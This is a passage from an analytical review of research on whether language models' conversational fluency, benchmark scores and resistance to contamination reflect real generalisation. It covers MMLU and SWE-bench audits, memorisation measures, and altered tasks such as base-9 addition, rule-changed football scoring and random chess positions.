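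The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Much as in the invented example of models that almost always explain well, the definitions were right so often that they could hardly distinguish the concepts a model can use from those it cannot. Suppose a model can use half of the concepts. Even if it defined all of those correctly, it would also have to define about 88 per cent of the others correctly to reach 94.2 per cent overall. A correct definition could then raise the probability that it can use a concept from 50 to 53 per cent at most.

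The study's main weakness is that it relies on a comparison with people but reports no human scores on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who can define these concepts can use them, and support this with examples of mistakes that such people wouldn't make. That seems safe for rhymes but less safe for the psychological biases, where models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and experts supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with those experts sometimes.

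The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were consistent by asking it to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify it. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. Reasoning may therefore have removed much of the inconsistency, but a gap between explaining concepts and using them remained, since DeepSeek R1 still failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may be quite different now.

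People usually decide which tasks to give a model after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task.

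For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They don't assume that a model that is good at one thing is good at everything. When they did change their estimate, a small language model could learn to predict how. But the abilities of language models may not follow the same pattern.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better, but its user may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of questions from the three areas, it will get a third of them wrong, while the user of the first model asks only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.

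The researchers found something similar when they compared real models with people's expectations. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes mattered little, but larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes mattered more, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. Participants were judging how unnamed models would do on exam questions, not having long conversations with them, and people have had much more practice with chat models since 2024. But better average performance doesn't automatically solve the problem of overconfidence.

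### Where abilities do rise together

Language models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found that three related factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores better than one.

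These findings are strong evidence that a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on others. They are weaker evidence about conversation, because most of the tests were exams with fixed answers. Many of the models on Ilić's leaderboard were variants of the same few base models, so he had fewer independent cases than models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the same regularity to practical use. It combines scores from many tests by giving each model m a capability C and each test t a difficulty D and a slope α, and then finding the values that best fit

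expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−αₜ(Cₘ − Dₜ)))

Epoch's index can compare models that were never run on the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. But its formula gives each model only one number for capability, which assumes a general factor, so the index can't be evidence that one exists. The evidence would be how well the formula predicts scores that Epoch left out when fitting it. It would mispredict the scores of a model that is unusually good at chat and bad at proofs.

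Chat-preference rankings are the most direct measure of conversational success. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking site, type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their matchups. Models with high ratings have usually also done well on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

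The rankings have known flaws, though. Voters tend to favour longer and more neatly formatted answers, so the site introduced ratings that adjust for style. Developers can also choose which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each get a rating with some random error, the highest rating will typically be about two standard errors too high. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version it released to the public ranked far lower.

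Even Gudibande and colleagues found that answer ratings and factual test scores both improved when they moved to larger base models instead of adding more imitation data.

### Why a correlation across models can mislead a user

A larger base model, trained on more and better text, is likely to be better at both conversation and proofs. That common cause can produce a strong correlation across models, even if training for conversation does nothing for proofs. Nor does the correlation have to hold from one subject to another within a single model, which is what matters to a user who has already chosen one. These scores are invented:

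| Model | Tax: conversation | Tax: tasks | Gardening: conversation | Gardening: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 75 | 35 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

Within each subject, the models that talk better also do better at the tasks, and the correlation is perfect. Someone comparing the three models would therefore be right to choose C, the best of them. But all three talk better about tax than about gardening and do worse at tax tasks than at gardening tasks, so it would be a mistake to trust C more with tax because it talks better about it. The correlation also shows only which models are better than others, not whether any is good enough, and C still fails half its tax tasks.

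An experiment could settle which situation real models are in. Experts would question many current models about many subjects and rate each conversation. Other people, without seeing those ratings, would score each model on tasks from the same subjects. After subtracting each model's average and each subject's average, the researchers could check whether a model does better at tasks in the subjects it discusses unusually well. A strong correlation would support the interviewer's inference, and one near zero would mean that conversation helps only to choose between models. The researchers could then train some of the models purely for conversation and repeat the test to see whether the correlation persists.

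An accountant can test a model directly on her own files. If she picks 59 accounts at random and the model gets every one right, she can be 95 per cent confident that it would make mistakes on fewer than 5 per cent of the rest.

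## Whether the answers were already in the training data

Many of the tests used to support claims about chat models' breadth have been on the web for years, often with their answers, and developers train on a large part of the web. The training data may therefore contain test questions or close variants of them, which is known as contamination. A model could score well on a badly contaminated test just by memorising the answers. This is less of a concern when an accountant tests a model on her own files, because she can be fairly confident that it has never seen them.

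### Seeing the exam early

Verbatim copies are the simplest kind of contamination. A program that gathers web pages for training can pick up the file researchers published a test in. Paraphrases enter the training data when somebody translates a question, discusses it on a forum or changes the names in it for a worksheet.

Synthetic exercises are harder to judge. A developer can have a language model write thousands of new problems in the style of a test without using any of the test's own questions. A model trained on these problems is much like Sutskever's student who practised for 10,000 hours. Its score may reflect real generalisation to new problems of the same kind but be a poor guide to its performance on less similar tasks.

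Researchers can search training data for test questions if the data are open. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, searched the Pile, the open collection of about 207 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models, for runs of 8 and 14 words from their test questions, and found none. Such a search can easily miss reworded questions, because changing only the eighth and sixteenth words of a twenty-word question breaks all 13 of its eight-word runs. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that reworded test questions in the training data can affect scores even when such searches miss them.

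Most developers keep their training data secret, but researchers can still test whether a model was trained on a particular multiple-choice question. They hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is right, and ask it to restore the hidden text. Knowledge of the subject helps little with the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that restores it word for word was probably trained on the question. The method works badly when the options follow a pattern, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the model can work out the hidden option from the others.

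The dates of questions can also help to show whether a model was trained on them. Training text that ends in June can't contain questions written in July. A sharp fall in accuracy from June's questions to July's suggests that the older ones were in the training text, unless the newer ones are harder. Testing a second model with a later cut-off can help to check this, because its accuracy should also fall if the newer questions are harder.

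Researchers can also write a new version of a test, with different questions of the same style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Those models are long out of date, but this method is still the most direct way to measure how much familiarity with particular questions raises a model's score. Both versions need many questions, because chance alone can produce a gap between the scores. If each version has 1,000 questions and a model gets about 80 per cent right, that gap could be 3.5 percentage points.

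| Method | What it requires | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Open training data | Detects | Mostly misses | Misses |
| Masking an option | Access to the model | Detects | Sometimes detects | Misses |
| Scores before and after the cut-off | Dated questions of equal difficulty | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Fresh twin | New questions of equal difficulty | Detects | Detects | Misses |

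All four miss synthetic exercises, since practice at a kind of question helps with old and new examples alike.

### An audit of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and developers have quoted scores on it for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs that exam material had been in the training data of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

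They first took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each one. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word runs. About 71 questions, or 13.8 per cent, met both conditions. The rate was 18.1 per cent in science and technology subjects and 10.3 per cent in the humanities. The rates for single subjects are too noisy to be much use, since the 66.7 per cent for philosophy means six questions out of nine. A match also shows only that a question is on the web now, and a question could be in the training data even if the search engine didn't find it.

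Reddy and Karmakar next had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions, once in different words and once with the main subjects described indirectly instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent on the originals to 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions, a total drop of 7 points. Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, did slightly better on them. Some of the drop may be unrelated to memory, because the indirect versions add the step of working out what a description refers to. The breakdown by subject also gives an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7, for what should be the same answers.

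Masking gave the highest rate. The researchers hid a wrong option in each of the 513 questions and, separately, a word in the question itself. They flagged a question if the model restored at least half of the option or the exact word, and on average they flagged 72.5 per cent of questions. They compare the word test with picking words at random, which would succeed about 0.002 per cent of the time. But filling in missing words is close to what language models are trained to do, and a good model will often succeed with a sentence it has never seen. Without a control set of questions that the models could not have seen, nobody can tell how much of the 72.5 per cent is ordinary guessing.

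Reddy and Karmakar's strictest measure is more convincing. Five of the six models restored the hidden wrong option word for word between 13 and 21 per cent of the time, which is hard to do by guessing unless the option is a stock phrase like "none of the above". The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never restored an option or a word exactly, and in the rewording test it got only 29 per cent of the original questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Reddy and Karmakar infer that it had stored the exam in a compressed, conceptual form. A fault in how they collected or read its answers seems more likely, given how well it does on far harder tests.

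### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a solution that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning it. The two problems affect scores in opposite directions, though they are easy to confuse.

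One reason was that many of the tests are faulty. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. In one case the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Faults like this make models look worse than they are, regardless of what was in their training data.

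The other reason was contamination. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 fifteen turns to try to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its audit shows that these models had seen some of the problems, but not how many.

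The two defects can also combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's working included a recollection that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model could therefore pass an unfair test by remembering the software. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems without prior exposure, the highest score without it would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so a gain of a few points near the top of the scale could easily come from exposure.

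OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken too, for reasons other than contamination. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

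### Tracing answers to documents

Even if an answer was in the training data, the model may have worked it out. Wang and colleagues looked for statistical traces of recall in the Pythia models. They took pairs of related phrases, one from a question (q) and one from its answer (a), and used the Pile to estimate how strongly q suggests a:

P(a | q) = (documents containing both a and q) / (occurrences of q)

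They then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers that were more likely according to these counts. For TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the rank correlation reached more than 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU, the correlation was generally stronger for questions that mainly require knowledge than for those that require reasoning. They found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K's word problems. Larger models also produced more translations whose paired phrases appear together in no document in the Pile, so the models can't have copied those pairs.

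The GSM8K result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5 per cent of the problems right and so had little reasoning to trace. The translation result is better evidence, since the larger models could translate to some extent.

Ruis and colleagues instead estimated which documents had shaped each answer. The obvious method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes, but this would be hopeless for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model alone:

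influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss on the document, and ∇ denotes how each changes with the weights. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves around the current weights. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

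The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematical questions often demonstrated the method. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to the others, which used different numbers. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps, but these documents had not ranked among the most influential.

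The sample was 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rarer documents outside it might matter more. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which could easily include exercises modelled on a test. Still, the result is good evidence that the models were applying a method to new numbers, which a lookup table can't do. This is generalisation to new cases of the same kind. Because the method was in the training text, the result doesn't show how a model would handle a task for which nobody has written down a method.

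### Room for the exams but not for the web

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704 bits. Using the trained model reduces this number, because the model predicts part of the sequence, and the saving is the amount it has memorised. As they added data, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

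Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of small networks. All of these figures come from simplified set-ups, so applying them to chat models is an extrapolation.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could memorise only about 0.002 bits per token. The lower estimates leave even less. This limit is much tighter than the one implied by the file sizes Gilestro compared, so the model must handle most of its training text through patterns that many passages share.

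A set of exams, however, would fit easily. A test of 15,000 questions, each 100 tokens long, would take up 30 million bits even at an inefficient 20 bits per token. That is about a thousandth of the model's capacity, so the limit on memory doesn't rule out that a chat model has memorised every popular benchmark.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so the researchers attribute the completions to generalisation. This result is less reassuring for exam questions, because popular ones appear on many web pages. Ruis and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to leaked questions that occur often enough.

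### Recalled or merely predictable

Reproducing a passage exactly does not prove that a model memorised it. A model that prints the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the model with a reference model, typically a larger one trained on much more text. They count only what the reference can't predict:

memorised bits = log₂(p_model / p_reference), or zero if this is negative

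If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1/8 and the model gives it a probability of 1, the model has memorised 3 bits. An arithmetic problem that both can solve adds nothing to that count, even if it was in the training data.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a check for memorisation that needs no second model. In their example, a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may do so only because that is a common placeholder name. Their method divides the probability of an ending after its own opening by its average probability after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. Common endings get a low ratio, and only endings with a high ratio count as memorised.

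They applied this stricter standard to LLaMA and OPT base models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the usual standard labels as memorised failed it, as did about 40 per cent of passages known to occur only once in the training data. The researchers also compared the ratio with the more rigorous method of training a model with and without a given passage. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages on a much smaller model.

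Earlier studies that counted every exact reproduction as memorisation therefore probably overstated it, at least for names and stock phrases. The new ratio is less useful for exam answers. A model that can add should assign "91" a very high probability after "57 + 34 =" and a very low one after a random opening. The ratio would be high, so the sum would count as memorised even if the model had calculated it.

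### How much contamination can explain

The share of questions that a model has seen limits how far contamination can inflate its score. Reddy and Karmakar list an average accuracy of 74 per cent on MMLU. If a model had trained on all of the 13.8 per cent of questions they matched on the web, and got every one right, it would still need to get about 70 per cent of the others right to reach 74 per cent overall. Contamination at that rate can't explain much of the score. But if it had seen 72.5 per cent of the questions and got all of those right, it would need only about 5 per cent of the rest, which is less than it would get by guessing. The true rate is probably between the two, and for most chat models only the developer can find out.

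The comparisons of scores are more informative than the exposure rates. No model lost more than about 15 points on average when questions were reworded, although a stored question may still help a model answer a reworded version. The strongest models of 2024 scored only slightly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. On this evidence, contamination with copies and paraphrases could easily decide which of two leading models ranks higher on a public test, but it does not explain well how one model can pass exams in dozens of subjects. Training on synthetic exercises could explain more of that breadth, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they do.

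Test authors can keep copies and paraphrases of their questions out of the training data by writing the questions after the training cut-off or keeping them private. For GDPval, which OpenAI cites as an example to follow, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. Problems that no one had solved are safer still, because the training data could not have contained a solution. Even with these precautions, a model may have trained on similar problems, and a private question is no longer entirely private once someone has sent it to a company's model.

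Access to the training data would let researchers search for copies of test questions and see which exercises developers had modelled on a test. It wouldn't show how much a leaked question raises a score, but an experiment could. Researchers would write a new test, add a random half of its questions to the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3, and compare the model's scores on the two halves. They could then repeat the training, replacing the copies first with paraphrases and then with synthetic exercises in the same style. Because the exercises should help with both halves of the test, researchers would need to compare that model with one trained without them.

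## Whether performance holds up on altered and unfamiliar problems

Even if a test's questions never leaked, a developer may have trained a model on thousands of exercises much like them. To find out how far the model's skill extends, researchers can alter familiar problems so that the same method still solves them but memorised answers don't, then measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

### The same method in an unfamiliar setting

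In ordinary arithmetic, 57 + 34 is 91. In base 9, columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 4 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 102. Anyone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the procedure, but having memorised many ordinary sums is little help.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on altered tasks, including addition in base 9. GPT-4 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. They also asked easy questions about the altered conditions to check that the model understood them. GPT-4 still solved a fair number of the altered problems, so it had some general skill, but its performance depended heavily on the usual setting.

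A drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9 addition is hard to interpret without a comparison with people. Most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9, because they have never practised it, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. The drop does show that a model's high score in base 10 overstates how well it will do at other kinds of addition.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same and varied how likely the answer was. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The same mechanical procedure should work equally well for any message. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Apparently the model was partly decoding and partly relying on which words usually go together. In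 2024 the same group tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which did far better overall but was still more accurate on likely messages.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered school word problems. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview. However, school problems rarely contain a useless number, so a pupil might also assume that the five had to be used. The drop therefore partly reflects how much a model relies on exam questions following the usual conventions.

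### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that get larger while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. Near that point they also began to write out less reasoning as the puzzles grew. Giving the models the algorithm made little difference.

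Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would need about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. He also noticed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't all get across under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The researchers had counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote a correct one.

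Lawsen was right on both points, but they don't explain all the failures. The models were already doing badly at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. That is roughly 10,000 tokens, within the limit. One wrong move ruins a solution, so a model that made one mistake per thousand moves would complete ten disks only 36 per cent of the time. Some of the collapse may therefore reflect occasional slips over a long sequence. Lawsen's alternative also has a problem, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing one is a familiar task.

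A river-crossing puzzle with three pairs is more informative about generalisation. It can be solved in only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, even though the model could write out the 31 moves for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. The token limit and the unsolvable cases can't explain this difference. The Apple researchers suspected that examples of that river crossing are rare on the web. Familiarity can explain the difference, though the two puzzles also differ in how hard it is to find the next move.

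### Changing what counts as a goal

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses problems too short for length to matter. The model reads a short commentary on a football shoot-out with five shots a side and has to name the winner. In the altered versions, a team might score by missing the net, win by having the lowest score, or earn ice cream instead of points. The counting is the same in every version. The researchers gave 14 models 100 matches under each set of rules.

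| Rules | Cheaper chat models | More expensive chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary football | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Goals earn ice cream | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Misses score | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Misses score, and players shoot a net at a ball | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

Replacing points with ice cream hardly changed the models' accuracy, but reversing what scores a point lowered it, at least for the chat models without extended reasoning. Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 81 per cent on ordinary football to 48 per cent when misses scored points. If each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, about a quarter of matches end in a draw, and reversing the scoring changes the winner of all the others. A model that always ignored the new rule would therefore get about 25 per cent right, so Gemma must have applied it some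 of the time.

Albright and colleagues had hoped to find out whether models fall back on what they know about real football. They looked at the models' confidence in each word of their answers and found that it was lower in wrong answers than in right ones. They acknowledge that this could mean the models were just making random errors.

They also report that average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 81.8 per cent when they added three solved examples to the prompt, but they had chosen the questions for that condition from the half that models had found hardest. Accuracy on ordinary football fell by almost as much, so unfamiliar rules can't be the main reason for the drop.

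The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, both from the first half of 2025, made no mistakes without the examples. A simple rule change that caused errors in earlier models therefore stopped being a useful test quite quickly, and researchers need harder problems to find the limits of newer models.

### Chess positions that no game would reach

Chess has fixed rules and roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, while masters play the same openings thousands of times. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to estimate how familiar a position would be to a model without access to its training data. They prepared three sets of 500 positions:

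- Opening positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Random-play positions, which result from ten random legal moves by each side and don't appear in the database.
- Random-placement positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on randomly chosen squares.

Random-play positions still look something like the early part of a game. Random-placement positions usually don't, and many could never arise in one.

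The researchers gave each model a position as a line of text and asked for the best move, with a reason of no more than three sentences. They then used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, to value the position before and after the move:

centipawn loss = value before − value after

A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. The researchers counted negative losses as zero, capped losses at 1,000, and scored each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder.

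Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both at their lowest reasoning settings, did much worse as the positions became stranger.

| | Opening | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |

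Claude's 72 per cent rate of illegal moves includes answers that were cut off. The researchers had limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random-placement positions reached that limit because it began by reasoning in prose instead of using the required fixed format. Among the other 300, the rate was still high, at 54.3 per cent. Those 300 aren't a random sample, so the rate without a limit could be higher or lower.

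Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence of poor generalisation. A good move may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but a knight moves the same way in every position. Someone who knows the rules should take longer over an unfamiliar position but not make more illegal moves.

The paper's breakdown of the errors suggests a narrower explanation for many of them. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must make a move that ends the attack. The side to move was in check in 54 per cent of random-placement positions, compared with 3.4 per cent of random-play positions and 0.4 per cent of opening positions. Depending on the model, 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves on random-placement boards came when the side to move was in check. In one illegal move, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made a capture with its knight while its king was in check.

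Only two of the 500 opening positions involved check, so a player who knew how every piece moves but had never learned to respond to check would rarely make an illegal move on them. Familiar positions therefore test fewer of the rules. But check doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves when it was not in check still rose from 32.7 per cent on random-play positions to 51.7 per cent on random-placement ones.

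### What reasoning did for GPT-5

Reasoning greatly changed GPT-5's results. With moderate reasoning, its average loss was 11.7 on opening positions, which the researchers compare to the play of advanced human players. On random-placement positions, the average loss was 298.8, roughly equivalent to losing a bishop or knight on every move. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per random-placement position.

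The study asked for each move in two notations. In one, moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's illegal moves from 65 to 12.4 per cent on random-placement boards and from 21 per cent to none on random-play boards. The remaining illegal moves came mostly when GPT-5 was in check. About a fifth of its moves were illegal in those positions, compared with less than 1 per cent when it was not in check.

Pleiss and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that current reasoning methods work "primarily as amplifiers of memorization". They calculate that with minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss on random-placement boards was about 16 times its loss on openings, and with moderate reasoning about 25 times. The improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% on openings and 3.8% on random-placement boards.

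The numbers don't support this very well. By the researchers' percentages, reasoning cut the average loss from about 51 to 12 on openings and from about 846 to 299 on random-placement boards. The ratio of the second loss to the first rose because the loss on openings fell to almost nothing. A model that played every opening perfectly would have an infinite ratio even if it played almost as well elsewhere. The improvement per token fell mainly because GPT-5 wrote five times as much about the unfamiliar positions. It is also hard to see why reasoning would prevent so many illegal moves on boards that occur in no game if it only retrieved stored games.

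The study also describes diminishing returns from one GPT generation to the next. Across all three sets, illegal moves fell from 74.7 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 41.5 with GPT-4o and 33.8 with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning. But raising GPT-5's reasoning to moderate cut its average loss by 72 per cent, a much bigger gain than the improvement over GPT-4o. The slowdown therefore applies only to models that answer almost immediately.

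The quality of the moves is harder to interpret than their legality, because strange positions may be harder to play. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss still ranged from 3.9 on its best set to 53.7 on its worst. Leela also trained on ordinary games, so random boards may be unfamiliar to it as well as hard. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers tried leaving out illegal moves and dividing each model's loss by that of a player who picks legal moves at random. On this measure, none of the GPT models without moderate reasoning beat random choice on random-placement boards, whereas GPT-5 was about four times better than random on openings.

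The researchers did not test people on the 1,500 positions. They cite an experiment in which both expert and novice players made errors less than 1 per cent of the time on a simple task about check, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That is some reason to expect people to follow the rules on random boards, but recognising check is easier than choosing a move. The models also read each board as a string of characters, and some of their mistakes may come from misreading the unusual strings that odd boards produce.

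The models are also no longer the newest. The study tested GPT-5 in autumn 2025 and has no results for Claude or Gemini with substantial reasoning. The researchers propose useful follow-ups, which include comparing the models with people and giving the models a full list of legal moves, to separate breaking the rules from playing badly. They also suggest using rare positions that could arise in real games and that match common ones in material and number of legal moves. If a current reasoning model still did much worse than people on the rare positions, unfamiliarity would be a far more convincing explanation than difficulty.

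### A new rule for every puzzle

Random boards change the position and keep a game whose rules every model has read about. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests change the rules themselves.

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells. All the pairs follow one unstated rule, which the system has to apply to another input, and the rule changes from task to task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of rules, such as making objects fall as if under gravity or deleting everything except the largest structure. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format, but its tasks are more complex.

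Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest solved 24 per cent of its private tasks. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

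These scores may not require much general ability. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, in about four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set when allowed two attempts at each task. Its designers had built the grid layout into the network and trained it on many variations of the example tasks. It solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, and it presumably couldn't hold a conversation or do bookkeeping. Like Deep Blue in chess, the model did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first test, without having general intelligence.

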